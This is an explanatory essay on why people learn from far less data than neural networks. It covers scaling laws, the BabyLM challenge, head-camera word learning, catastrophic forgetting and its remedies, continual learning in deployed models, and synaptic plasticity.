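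The comparison has two other faults. Companies want a car that copes with rare emergencies over millions of trips, whereas a newly qualified teenager is allowed to drive with a much worse record. The car's network must also fit in the memory of an onboard computer, which limits its size, and smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same error. One recent Tesla computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights at half a byte each.

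However, nobody has produced a competent driver by giving a general learning program 16 years' worth of ordinary sights and sounds and then 20 hours of driving lessons. Such a program would be very valuable to either company. Someone might be able to build one now with enough computing power, but until somebody does, the teenager remains the more efficient learner, even counting the earlier experience.

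Patel's strongest evidence concerns models that have already been pretrained. He says each professional skill still takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write sample answers and marking schemes for tasks as narrow as turning old documents into tidy Word files. The model then attempts each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. Evolution and childhood can't explain this gap, because both the person and the model start with a large prior.

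But Patel is describing the training that companies pay for, and they have little reason to find out how little would be enough, since, as he says, they can spread the cost over billions of later sessions. Pretrained models can also learn some things from very little data. A model given the manual for an unfamiliar programming library can often use the library at once through in-context learning, with about as much instruction as a person would want. The gap Patel describes is widest for skills that models have to learn by changing their weights in training.

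### Whether a bigger network would need less

The brain may learn from little data because it is so large. Patel puts its 100 trillion synapses beside his estimate of 5 trillion weights for a frontier model, a factor of 20. We can estimate what that would save from a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size and the amount of its training data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted their results with

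error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error any model would still have, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the error from the model being too small, and the third is the error from having too little data. The fit, widely known as Chinchilla after the team's model, gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D. If a company with a fixed budget makes its model 1% larger, it has to use about 1% less data. The size term then falls by α% of itself and the data term rises by β% of itself. At the best split these two changes cancel:

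α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now let the model grow without limit. The size term vanishes, so the data term can rise to take up the whole of that sum without making the error any worse. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that now suffices, then

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

and so

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the 2022 constants this comes to about 8.5. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the Chinchilla data, found faults in the original fit and estimated α ≈ 0.35 and β ≈ 0.37, which give about 7. Both results roughly support Patel's estimate of about 10. An infinitely large model would still need around 2 trillion tokens to match one that had split its compute well between model size and data and trained on 15 trillion, and 2 trillion is 10,000 times a person's 200 million. A model only 20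 times larger, the size of the brain on Patel's figures, would reduce the data needed by a factor of four or five.

However, the calculation applies only to models with the best split between size and data. Companies often train a smaller model on far more data than that, because small models are cheaper to run, and such a model has much more to gain from size. The smallest Llama 3.1 has 8 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the same formula, an infinitely large network could match its error with about 55 times less data using the 2022 constants, or about 170 times less using the corrected ones. It would still need roughly 1,400 or 450 times as many tokens, respectively, as a person hears and reads. Size could therefore explain more of the gap than Patel allows, but nowhere near all of it.

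Extending any of this to brains is risky. Hoffmann's largest models had about 16 billion weights, so a network the size of a brain would be thousands of times larger than any used to fit the formula. Nobody knows how many weights correspond to one synapse. In 2021, one group needed an artificial network with five to eight layers to imitate a single cortical nerve cell. The formula also describes error at predicting the next token, which people do worse than language models, so it isn't clear where on the curve to put a person.

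Patel concludes that "humans are on a different scaling curve altogether", and he may well be right. The constants describe one type of network trained on one type of data. A learner with a better prior, or one that chooses what to look at next, could have a different curve even if it updated its weights in much the same way.

### Language models on a child's share of words

A more direct approach is to give a language model about as many words as a child hears and see what it learns. Researchers have done this every year since 2023 in a competition, the BabyLM challenge. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth round, which keeps the two standard limits of 10 million and 100 million words and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. ACL's *The 2nd BabyLM Workshop* lists the meeting for that round on 28 October 2026, so the latest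 official results are from November 2025.

The organisers supply a corpus of transcribed conversations with children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopaedia articles, though entrants may assemble their own. Since 2025 they have also limited models to ten passes over their training data, which is 10 million or 100 million words depending on the track. A model in the larger track can therefore train on a billion words, counting repeats, which is more than any child hears. The organisers of an earlier round defended repetition by arguing that people can go back over what they remember. Bazin and colleagues object that this argument assumes, without evidence, a good deal about how children learn grammar.

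The most familiar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model they reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. A single person scores close to 90%, and the pooled judgement of 20 people scores 96%. On ordinary grammar, then, a network trained on about as many words as a child hears gets most of the way from guessing to human accuracy, and most of that gain comes from the first 10 million words.

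Small language models do much worse on the constructions that linguists have argued about longest. To turn "the boy who is sleeping can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front. A learner who had picked up the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb would say "is the boy who sleeping can swim?" Noam Chomsky and others have argued that children hear too few informative examples to rule out the simpler rule, and so must be born with some knowledge of grammar. In the work that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, small language models hardly beat chance at forming questions. In one study they cite, training on more text made little difference, up to the study's maximum of 50 million words.

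Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models don't refute Chomsky's argument, though some psycholinguists and philosophers claim that language models do. They add that the models' failures don't prove him right either, because a different network with no inborn grammar might succeed. Wilcox (2025), one of the organisers, views the first round more favourably, saying it showed that a model can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-scale dataset, though not yet by cognitively plausible means.

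The 2025 results also show how hard it has become to improve on earlier entries. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports separate prizes for language tasks and for resemblance to people, measured by such things as reading times and the order in which children learn words. On language tasks, the winner trained on 10 million words was a network that fills in missing words and gets extra practice on those it predicts poorly. It scored 58.3, one point above the best version of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. With 100 million words, the winner was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with varying amounts missing. It scored 58.4, while the best GPT-BERT version scored 63.0, so the previous year's design would have won again.

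On BLiMP, some models in the larger track came close to Llama 70B, a far larger model trained on vastly more text. They fell well short of it, and of people, on GLUE, a set of comprehension tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On a newer test of everyday physical sense, the leading entries in the 10-million-word track of the 2026 round scored between 36 and 41, where guessing would score 37.5. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports these scores from the public leaderboard of 8 September, on which the team's own entry ranked first.

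Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing the models by typing in each question with no worked examples, instead of training them separately on each comprehension task. They found that models with so little training data couldn't use in-context learning reliably. Earlier research they cite found that the internal mechanisms for it appear only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In-context learning makes frontier models look like quick learners, but they need a great deal of data to acquire it, whereas a child can pick up the rules of a game from a short explanation long before hearing a billion words.

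### Ordering the lessons

Ranking text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical depth, and training a model on the easiest material first, has not consistently improved scores. It was still the most popular approach in the 2025 round, as it had been in the first two. It imitates how children hear language, since parents simplify their speech for small children and the sentences children hear get more complicated as they grow up. The best entries have instead changed the network's design or its training task. Choosing what the network practises based on its own mistakes has also worked better than these rankings, as in the winning fill-in-the-blank entry.

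There are exceptions. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that a curriculum slightly lowered one model's accuracy on BLiMP but raised its score by 8.5 points on a supplementary test that includes question answering.

Child-directed speech hasn't consistently helped language models either. In one comparison, GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models compute differently, because a good model of a child ought to benefit from the kind of input a child gets. Their inference is reasonable but far from conclusive, because developmental researchers disagree about how much such speech helps children, and those who studied the Tsimane of Bolivia found that children there hear very little of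 it.

Some of the recent gains have come from data that no child could get. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, had a large language model summarise and translate the English corpus, then trained a small model on the result. Together with a larger network and a vocabulary of single characters, this put the small model 11 points above their baseline and first in the multilingual track when they submitted it. The small model stayed within its word limit, but a model trained on far more text had produced those words, so the limit is a less accurate measure of the small model's experience.

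### Sixty-one hours with one child

BabyLM models mostly learn from text alone, so they can't show whether seeing things would help. The challenge has a track that adds pictures, but its models have done worse on language than the best text-only ones. Charpentier and colleagues think the rules for handling images may be part of the reason. A 2024 study in *Science* came closer to a child's actual experience. Wai Keen Vong, Wentao Wang, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head for short periods between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking life over those months, and they also had transcripts of what people said to him.

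The network had one part for images and another for words. Training pushed the two parts to give similar internal descriptions to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different descriptions to frames and words from different moments. If "ball" was often spoken while something round was in view, the word's description would gradually become more like those of round things. Nobody built in any knowledge of objects or told the network which part of a scene a word referred to. It learned from about 600,000 frames and 250,000 spoken words.

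The researchers then showed the network four pictures and a word and had it choose the matching picture. On 22 kinds of object, with pictures taken from the child's own video, it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, several hundred times as many as the network had, scored about 67% on the same test. When the team shuffled the training data so that words no longer went with the right frames, performance fell to about chance, so the network had learned the words from what was in view when people said them.

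The network's accuracy fell to about 35% on pictures from outside the child's home, which showed 64 kinds of object on plain backgrounds. It could recognise unfamiliar examples of some words, but not most. By the age of two, many children say a few hundred words and have begun to join them together. The network learned to match some nouns to pictures, and the test did not involve speaking or following a sentence. Its words also came as typed transcripts, whereas the child had to find them in a continuous stream of sound. But he had the other 99% of his waking hours to learn from, and he could handle objects.

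## Learning one thing after another: experiments and deployed systems

The network that learned words from one child's head camera trained on his 61 hours of video many times, in shuffled order. The child lived through those hours once, in order. Shuffling matters a lot because a neural network tends to lose an old skill when it trains only on a new one. People are much better at continual learning, which means learning new things one after another while keeping what they learned before.

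### How new learning erases old

Take a single unit that rates moves in two board games, where +1 means a good move and −1 a bad one. Its first input, x₁, is 1 if the move captures a piece. Its second, x₂, is 1 in game A and 0 in game B. Captures are good in game A. In game B the players try to get rid of their pieces, so captures are bad. To keep the sums easy, the unit has no nonlinearity:

rating = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

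Both weights start at 0, and the unit trains on game A alone. A capture there has inputs 1 and 1 and should score +1. The two weights receive equal corrections and end at 0.5 each. Then training switches to game B, where a capture has inputs 1 and 0 and should score −1. Only w₁ affects the answer, so only w₁ changes, and it falls to −1. The unit is now perfect at game B, but in game A it rates a capture at

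−1 + 0.5 = −0.5

which is on the wrong side of zero. The unit has room for both games, since w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 2 would give the right answer in each. Training on game B alone never finds those weights, because no example from game A comes up to show that anything has gone wrong.

Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* attributes it to overlap among the patterns in which a network stores what it has learned. A network also needs that overlap to generalise, so removing all of it would be a poor solution.

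Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. They trained a network on sums that involve the number one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right, then trained it on sums that involve two. It quickly lost the ability to do the first set. They also imitated a 1959 memory experiment in which people learned a list of word pairs and then learned new partners for the same cue words. People still remembered about half of the old partners at the end, but the network remembered almost none after a few rounds. To match people, a machine would not need perfect memory, but its forgetting would have to be gradual and partial.

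In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly suggested that the brain might manage this with two parts that learn at different speeds, a theory called complementary learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep inside the brain, stores an experience quickly in a pattern of activity that overlaps little with others. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly through overlapping patterns, and so picks up what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus later replays what it has stored, and the cortex learns it gradually, mixed with older material.

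They illustrated the point with a network that had already learned some facts about birds and fish. When they then trained it only on the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly, it learned quickly but lost some of what it had learned about the other animals. When they mixed the penguin in with the other animals, it learned more slowly and lost little.

The theory fits the finding that people who lose the hippocampus can no longer form lasting memories of events, though they keep many old ones. It describes a division of labour but does not explain how individual synapses retain what they have stored. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* still describes how the human brain learns continually as an open question.

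### What the remedies cost

Replay is the standard remedy in machines. The network keeps practising old examples while it learns new ones, much as a student of Spanish might keep up French lessons. In the two-game example, suppose that each update adds the corrections from one capture in each game, with a learning rate of 0.5. At the switch, game A has no error to correct, so only game B's correction applies, and w₁ falls from 0.5 to −0.25. The rating of a capture in game A drops from 1 to 0.25, which leaves an error in game A too. On the next update w₂ rises to 0.88, and the rating recovers to 0.63. Eventually the weights reach −1 and 2, and the ratings are correct in both games.

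The unit temporarily forgot part of game A even though it never stopped practising it. Smaller updates make the dip shallower, but the rating still falls to about 0.59. Real networks do the same, and researchers paid little attention because they usually tested a network only when training had finished. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) tested throughout training, found substantial forgetting followed by recovery, and named it the stability gap. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) found the gap even when the network rehearsed all its old data, so better replay alone won't remove it. According to *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024), other researchers have seen something similar when large language models continue their pretraining on new text.

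The larger drawback of replay is that it requires storing the old data and doing extra training, and both requirements grow with each new task.

Elastic weight consolidation avoids storing old examples. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), which appeared in a journal the following year. They took the idea from evidence that the brain protects synapses that hold earlier learning. After a network has learned one task, the method estimates how much each weight matters to it. On the next task the network minimises

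error on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the old value of a weight, Fᵢ is its importance to the old task, and λ sets how strongly the method resists change. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, with stiffer springs on the important ones.

The two-game unit is a hard case for this method. Both weights mattered equally to game A, so both springs are equally stiff. With squared error on game B and λ at 1, w₁ settles at −0.25. A capture then scores 0.25 in game A instead of 1, and −0.25 in game B instead of −1. Raising λ to 9 brings the score in game A back to 0.85, but the score in game B is then +0.35, so the unit has hardly begun to learn that captures are bad there. The perfect solution needs a large change in both weights. The method can't find it because it penalizes changes to each weight separately, ignoring that a rise in one could make up for a fall in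 the other.

Large networks usually do better than this because they have many weights that matter little to any particular old task. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on handwritten digits, making each new task by rotating the images or rearranging their pixels. Networks trained with elastic weight consolidation forgot much less than those trained in the ordinary way, but learned new tasks slightly less efficiently. These tasks are easy for a modern network. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) describes the method as promising but its wider use as unresolved.

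Another remedy is to add capacity. If game B had its own weight for captures, learning game B couldn't harm game A. But the network would grow with each task, and one skill would have less opportunity to help with another. The program also needs information about which game is being played to use the right weights. A bigger network with shared weights is a weaker form of the same remedy, since its internal patterns may overlap less. It isn't reliable, because some evidence suggests that larger language models forget more.

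Practice at learning tasks in sequence may also reduce forgetting. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) trained networks on one visual task after another, with continued practice on the old ones, and measured how fast they forgot a task when practice on it stopped. Apart from the first two tasks, the later a task came in the series, the more slowly the network forgot it. An adult in a psychology experiment has had decades of such practice. Some of the human advantage in continual learning could therefore come from earlier experience, just as knowing about keys and ladders helps people with new video games.

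### Losing the ability to learn

Even a network that forgot nothing could be a poor continual learner if it lost the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024. They gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. They measured only how well it learned the current task, so forgetting could not lower the score. Accuracy fell from about 89% on early tasks to 77% by the 2,000th, roughly the accuracy of a network with no middle layers.

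A new network starts with small, random, varied weights. After long training, many units give the same output whatever the input, and some weights grow so large that normal updates barely affect them. The team kept the network able to learn by resetting a small number of the least useful units as training went on. This does nothing to protect old skills, and a design that protects old weights more and more strongly could further reduce the network's ability to learn. A full solution has to preserve both old skills and the ability to learn new ones.

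### People and networks with the same lessons

These results suggest that people and networks handle a series of lessons quite differently, but Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) at Oxford found more resemblance than they had expected. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, about 300 people learned where six imaginary plants grow on a circular planet in summer and in winter. Every plant's winter position was the same angle from its summer one, for example 120 degrees clockwise. After 120 trials the participants moved on to six new plants, without being told that this was a new task. The angle stayed the same for one group, shifted by 30 degrees for another, and shifted by 180 degrees for a third. After another 120 trials, everyone went back to the first plants.

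Each person was paired with a small neural network that received the same plants in the same order with the same feedback. Both people and networks started the new plants well if the angle was the same or nearly the same as before, and badly if it was the opposite. When they returned to the first plants, both were more likely to use the wrong angle if the two angles were close. Learners who got more help from the old rule on the new plants also made more of these errors afterward.

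The researchers could see why this happened in the networks. When the second rule was 30 degrees from the first, the network reused the internal pattern it had built for the first rule and overwrote it. When the second rule was 180 degrees away, the network built a separate pattern and left the first intact. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also reports interference in both people and a network when two tasks were similar but not identical.

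In the Oxford study, the effect was much larger in networks than in people. Networks in the 30-degree group switched entirely to the new rule, and those in the 180-degree group did not switch at all. Among people, the probability of using the new rule was only about 0.2 higher in the 30-degree group than in the 180-degree group. The 30-degree average combines two kinds of people. Of the 80 in that group who had learned the new rule, 38 mostly used it on the old plants and 42 mostly kept the old rule. Holton and colleagues call the first kind lumpers and the second kind splitters.

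| Average score | Lumpers | Splitters |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy on first meeting the new plants (1 is perfect accuracy) | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy on a plant whose winter position they never learned | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on individual summer positions | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Plants correctly placed in the first or second half of the study | 75.5% | 90.2% |

Lumpers were better at applying the rule and splitters at remembering particular plants, so effort alone doesn't explain the difference between them. The team produced both types of learner in networks by changing the size of the random starting weights. Networks with small starting weights built a compact pattern around the rule, as lumpers seem to, while networks with large ones kept the plants distinct, as splitters seem to.

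This is good evidence that the trade-off affects any learner that reuses what it knows. The evidence that people and networks forget for the same reason is weaker. Nobody measured what happened in the participants' brains, and two values of one setting can reproduce the behaviour of two groups of people even if the groups differ for another reason. Some lumpers may also have remembered the old rule but assumed that the new one now applied everywhere, since nobody told them otherwise and they got no feedback on winter positions during the retest. The rule they lost was also one they had learned earlier in the same session, whereas a French speaker who learns Italian may mix up some words but doesn't lose French.

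People can benefit from seeing related examples in blocks, an order that harms networks. They often learn a simple rule better this way, but learn categories without a simple rule better when the examples are mixed. Psychologists have explained this with two learning systems, one for rules and one for gradual habits. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) obtained both effects from a single network by letting it learn in context and through its weights at the same time.

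In one of their tasks, an animal's colour set its position along one axis of a grid, and its species set its position along the other. The learner saw 9 of the 25 combinations and had to place the other 16. In an earlier experiment with people, 47 out of 58 managed this after blocked lessons and 36 out of 60 after mixed ones. A network that learned only through its weights forgot the first block while it studied the second, and it failed on the new combinations whatever the order. The researchers then trained a network on many tasks with simple rules so that it acquired in-context learning. This network solved new grids from nine examples and did better when the examples came in blocks.

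A network's two ways of learning, from its input and by changing its weights, affect each other because weights change in proportion to error. If the network has already worked out the rule from its input and gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, its weights change only a fiftieth as much as they would at 0.5, so it stores little for later even though it does well now.

Russin and colleagues tested this by randomly blocking the network's access to the examples in its input. The network learned more slowly, made more errors and so changed its weights more. Afterwards it remembered better when they tested it with no examples in its input. Experiments have similarly found that people learn more slowly but retain more when they must keep more in mind while learning.

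The match is impressive for such a simple mechanism, though the network did better with blocks because its practice tasks came in blocks. Two ordinary language models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, also did better with blocks without any such practice, so the effect looks less like an artefact. The researchers tested those models only in context, so the results from large models cover half of the theory. The researchers also predict that people will do better with mixed lessons if the grid is rotated so that neither colour nor species alone fixes a coordinate. The original experiment didn't test this, so the prediction could still fail.

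Researchers at Groningen and Leuven have asked whether people also have a stability gap. The University of Groningen's *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026), whose title means "Forgetful neural network shows how people learn", describes their article of November 2026 in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They think temporary forgetting in networks may help explain what happens in the brain. An experimenter looking for the gap in people would have to test an old skill repeatedly during the first minutes of learning a new one, while the person kept practising both. The Oxford study returned to the old plants only after the new lessons were over, so it would have missed any dip that people had already recovered from. A dip of the same shape in people would show a closer resemblance to networks than equal final scores would. Its absence would support the suggestion in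 *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* that networks and brains learn in fundamentally different ways.

None of these experiments can show how the brain protects a memory, but a modelling study of October 2026 suggests one possibility. A nerve cell receives signals through branches called dendrites, and other cells can damp down a single branch. The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) reports that this damping let the model form overlapping groups of cells for different memories without erasing the earlier ones. The same cell could therefore take part in both games while keeping its game A synapses on a branch that learning game B does not change.

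The idea has some support from living animals. *Leveraging dendritic properties to advance machine learning and neuro-inspired computing* cites a 2015 experiment by Joseph Cichon and Wen-Biao Gan, who found that different movement tasks strengthened synapses on separate dendrites. *Dendritic processing of spontaneous neuronal sequences for single-trial learning* describes an earlier model of the hippocampus that also used inhibition of dendrites to keep new memories from overwriting old ones. But nobody has yet confirmed the 2026 mechanism by experiment, which would require blocking the inhibition in an animal and seeing whether new learning then erased old memories.

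### What deployed models do instead

Companies have mostly avoided the problem in the models they sell by fixing the weights after training, so nothing a user types changes the weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes what companies use instead of updating the weights.

| Substitute | What changes | How long the effect lasts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
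| Long input | Only the text in front of the model | Until the text drops out of the input | Even a long input fills up |
| Stored notes and retrieval | A database outside the model | Until somebody deletes the entry | The model must find the right note and use it well |
| Added weights on a fixed model | A small extra set of weights | As long as they stay attached | Suits small changes better than large new skills |
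| Periodic retraining | The model's main weights | Carries over into the new version | Slow and costly, and needs old data mixed with the new |

Keeping the weights fixed has advantages for the company. If every conversation changed the model, hostile users could teach it to be racist, and many well-meant corrections might erase some of what it learned in training.

Given a long input, a model can learn quickly from instruction, as people can. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could take in about 2 million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words. At Patel's estimate of 32,000 words a day, that is about seven weeks of everything a person hears and reads. A model can use a rule from early in such an input without any risk to its older knowledge. This can help a great deal, as GPT-6 Astra showed when better handling of memory improved its results on the ARC games.

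A model that stores notes can keep some of the facts and events a person would remember. If it played the same unfamiliar board game every day, it could write down what went wrong, read the notes before the next game and play better. Judged by results, that is learning, and people use notebooks the same way. But people also learn things they couldn't write down, such as how to recognise a strong position at a glance. Notes help with that only if the model already has the skill to act on them.

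*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form lasting new ones. The comparison works well for facts and events but less well for skills. Henry Molaison, the best-known patient with this condition, got better over several days at tracing a star while looking at his hand in a mirror, although he didn't remember doing it before. By contrast, a deployed model with notes can look up what happened yesterday, but yesterday's practice hasn't changed its skills.

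Retraining does change a model's skills, and mixing new data with old resembles the slow learning of the cortex in the 1995 theory. However, the company chooses the mixture and every user receives the same new model, whereas a person's own experience changes that person overnight, without anyone assembling a dataset. The substitutes in the table therefore cover quick learning, a record of events and slow learning, but they lack a way for a model's own experience to pass steadily from its notes into its weights.

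### Models that change their weights in use

Google has published designs that try to supply some of this. Titans, from December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger model whose weights stay fixed. The memory updates its own weights during use when it receives surprising input. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues point out that a standard transformer works at only two speeds. Its attention responds to every new token, while the weights that store long-term knowledge do not change during use. Their design, Hope, adds a chain of blocks that update at speeds between these extremes. Blocks that update their weights often adapt and forget quickly, while those that update rarely keep what they learn for longer. If a fast block loses something, a slower one may still hold it and help restore it. Another part of Hope computes its own learning rate from the input, so the model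 partly controls how much each new item changes it.

The team tested whether Hope could learn categories presented one group at a time, then choose among all of them. They used three collections of text: requests to a digital assistant, questions from bank customers, and encyclopaedia entries. On all three, Hope was more accurate than the other continual learning methods they tried. It also beat ordinary in-context learning, the most interesting comparison because deployed models already use it.

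Sorting text into known categories requires much less learning than a year in a job. The designers also ran the comparison themselves. They chose to model only the early stage of memory storage, which starts as soon as something is learned, and left out the later replay of memories, which they consider at least as important. In the 1995 theory, replay moves new knowledge into the cortex without harming the old.

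Continual learning already has practical value in narrower systems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used records from the engineering company Bosch to predict when machines would need maintenance. Over five years the data came to cover 25 product configurations, and the factory kept making older ones as new ones arrived. Training on each new configuration and again on every earlier one would take 1 + 2 + … + 25 = 325 rounds instead of 25. The machines also produce too much sensor data to keep it all. Continual learning methods predicted better than the alternatives, including training only on the newest data and keeping a separate model for each configuration, and they reduced measures of cost by more than 40%. This is a long sequence, but each step was a variation on one job, whereas a person might learn to drive, then to cook, then to speak Dutch.

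### A blueprint for learning without engineers

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (March 2026) that protecting old knowledge is only part of the difficulty. They hold that a model learns "essentially nothing" once it is deployed, and that its builders do much of the learning for it. Engineers collect the data, decide when to switch from one kind of training to another, and check whether the result works. A toddler with a new toy does all this herself. She may bang it on the floor, watch another child play with it, or ask an adult for help, and she switches between these without anyone planning the lesson.

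The proposed design has three parts. System A learns by observation, building a model that predicts what will happen next. System B learns by acting and adjusting to the results. A's model narrows down which actions are worth trying, and B's actions produce more useful data than passive watching does. System M controls which of them learns, from what, and when, based on simple signals such as surprise, uncertainty or tiredness. It can also replay old memories for more practice. A language model's training has rough counterparts of A and B in pretraining and the learning from rewards that follows, but engineers make the decisions that M would make.

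Dupoux and colleagues would fix System M before the learner starts, as evolution might have done for animals. To find a good version, a computer would run many simulated lives, score each learner at the end of its life, and adjust the starting design. This would take an enormous amount of computation, because each life yields only one score and the search might need millions of lives.

They call the design a blueprint and have not built or tested any of it. They point to existing programs that contain fragments of it, including MuZero, which learns a model of each game it plays and plans with that model. These programs show that observation and action can work together in a limited setting, but not that a single controller could run the whole process in an open world.

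Their claim that deployed models learn nothing is accurate if learning requires a lasting change inside the model. It leaves out in-context learning and stored notes, which they treat as adaptation that users must bring about. But an agent that writes its own notes and decides when to consult them does a little of System M's work, even though its weights are fixed. Better storage would not answer their stronger point, which is about who chooses what a model learns.

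They expect that fully autonomous systems which learn across many areas are "probably decades away", so they clearly support the claim that machines are decades from learning as people do. Their reasons are the resources the search would require, the lack of realistic simulated worlds that run fast enough, and the difficulty of testing such systems. They don't argue that neuroscience must first explain the brain, and they say that a working system need not copy it. They also don't calculate how long the obstacles would take to overcome.

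One test they suggest is counting how many attempts people and machines need to learn a new video game. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels of the ARC games, without anything like System M. Another is counting the hours of exposure a system needs to learn a language as well as a child does. The small language models in the BabyLM challenge still fall short on that test.

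## What measurements of the brain show about learning, and what they leave unknown

Learners can be compared by counting attempts or hours of exposure, but comparing their mechanisms requires looking inside the brain. Jordan told Gomes in 2014 that "we have precious little idea how learning is actually taking place" in the brain. Several of the main findings about synapses were decades old by then, but he doubted that anyone knew how changes at synapses combine to produce a memory or a skill.

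### Synapses that strengthen

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. As a learning rule this is

change in w = η × x × y

where x is the activity of the sending cell and y that of the receiving cell. Compare it with the error-correcting rule for the unit that gave a player a 73% chance of winning. If the player had lost, the error rule would have lowered the weight for holding the centre by 0.5 × 0.73, or 0.37. Hebb's rule raises it by 0.37, and it does so after a win as well, because the result of the game does not appear in the formula. A brain that followed only this rule could learn which things occur together, but not which of them helped.

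In 1973, Timothy Bliss and Terje Lømo published the first strong evidence of lasting change in the connections between neurons. They sent rapid bursts of electrical pulses into the hippocampus of anaesthetised rabbits, and the receiving cells responded more strongly to single pulses for up to ten hours afterwards. Neuroscientists call this long-term potentiation. At many synapses it depends on the NMDA receptor, a molecule that lets calcium into the receiving cell only if a signal arrives while that cell is already active. This is roughly the coincidence Hebb proposed.

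Other experiments linked this to learning. In 1986 Richard Morris and colleagues gave rats a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, and the rats had trouble learning where a platform lay hidden in a pool of cloudy water. Nine years later, David Bannerman and colleagues found that the drug had little effect on rats that had already learned the task in a different pool. The receptor therefore matters for some part of learning the task, but it's hard to say which part.

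Natural practice also changes synapses on the cells relevant to the skill being learned. *Selective plasticity of layer 2/3 inputs* reports that as adult rats learned a skilled grasp, one set of inputs to the cells that control the wrist and digits more than doubled in strength, while the same inputs to cells that control the shoulder and arm did not strengthen.

Such experiments show the outcome of learning but not the rule that produced it. Researchers have worked out most of the rules in slices of brain tissue, where they can repeat an exact pattern of stimulation. According to *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns* (2022), whether lasting plasticity occurs amid the irregular activity of a living brain is one of the great unsolved questions. The experiments with grasping rats are evidence that lasting changes do occur, but it is much less certain that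 the rules found in slices are responsible for them.

### Milliseconds and seconds

Hebb did not say how close together the two cells had to fire. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo measured this in rat hippocampal cells grown in a dish. When the sending cell fired a few thousandths of a second before the receiving cell, and the researchers repeated the pairing 60 times, the synapse grew stronger. When the order was reversed, it grew weaker. This is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. The strengthening falls off with the delay roughly as

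e^(−delay / 20 milliseconds)

A delay of 10 milliseconds gives 61% of the maximum effect, and a delay of one second gives about 2 × 10⁻²² of it, which is effectively zero. But a player may wait minutes to find out whether a move was good.

Madar, Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity*, list further difficulties with the rule. It needs many pairings, so it can't easily explain learning from one or two experiences. Pairing single spikes has no effect when the fluid around the cells contains a natural amount of calcium, although bursts of spikes still work. But the rule may be more flexible than the early experiments suggested. Dembitskaya, Valtcheva and colleagues (2026), in *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window*, report that less regular firing extends the timing window to the timescale of behaviour.

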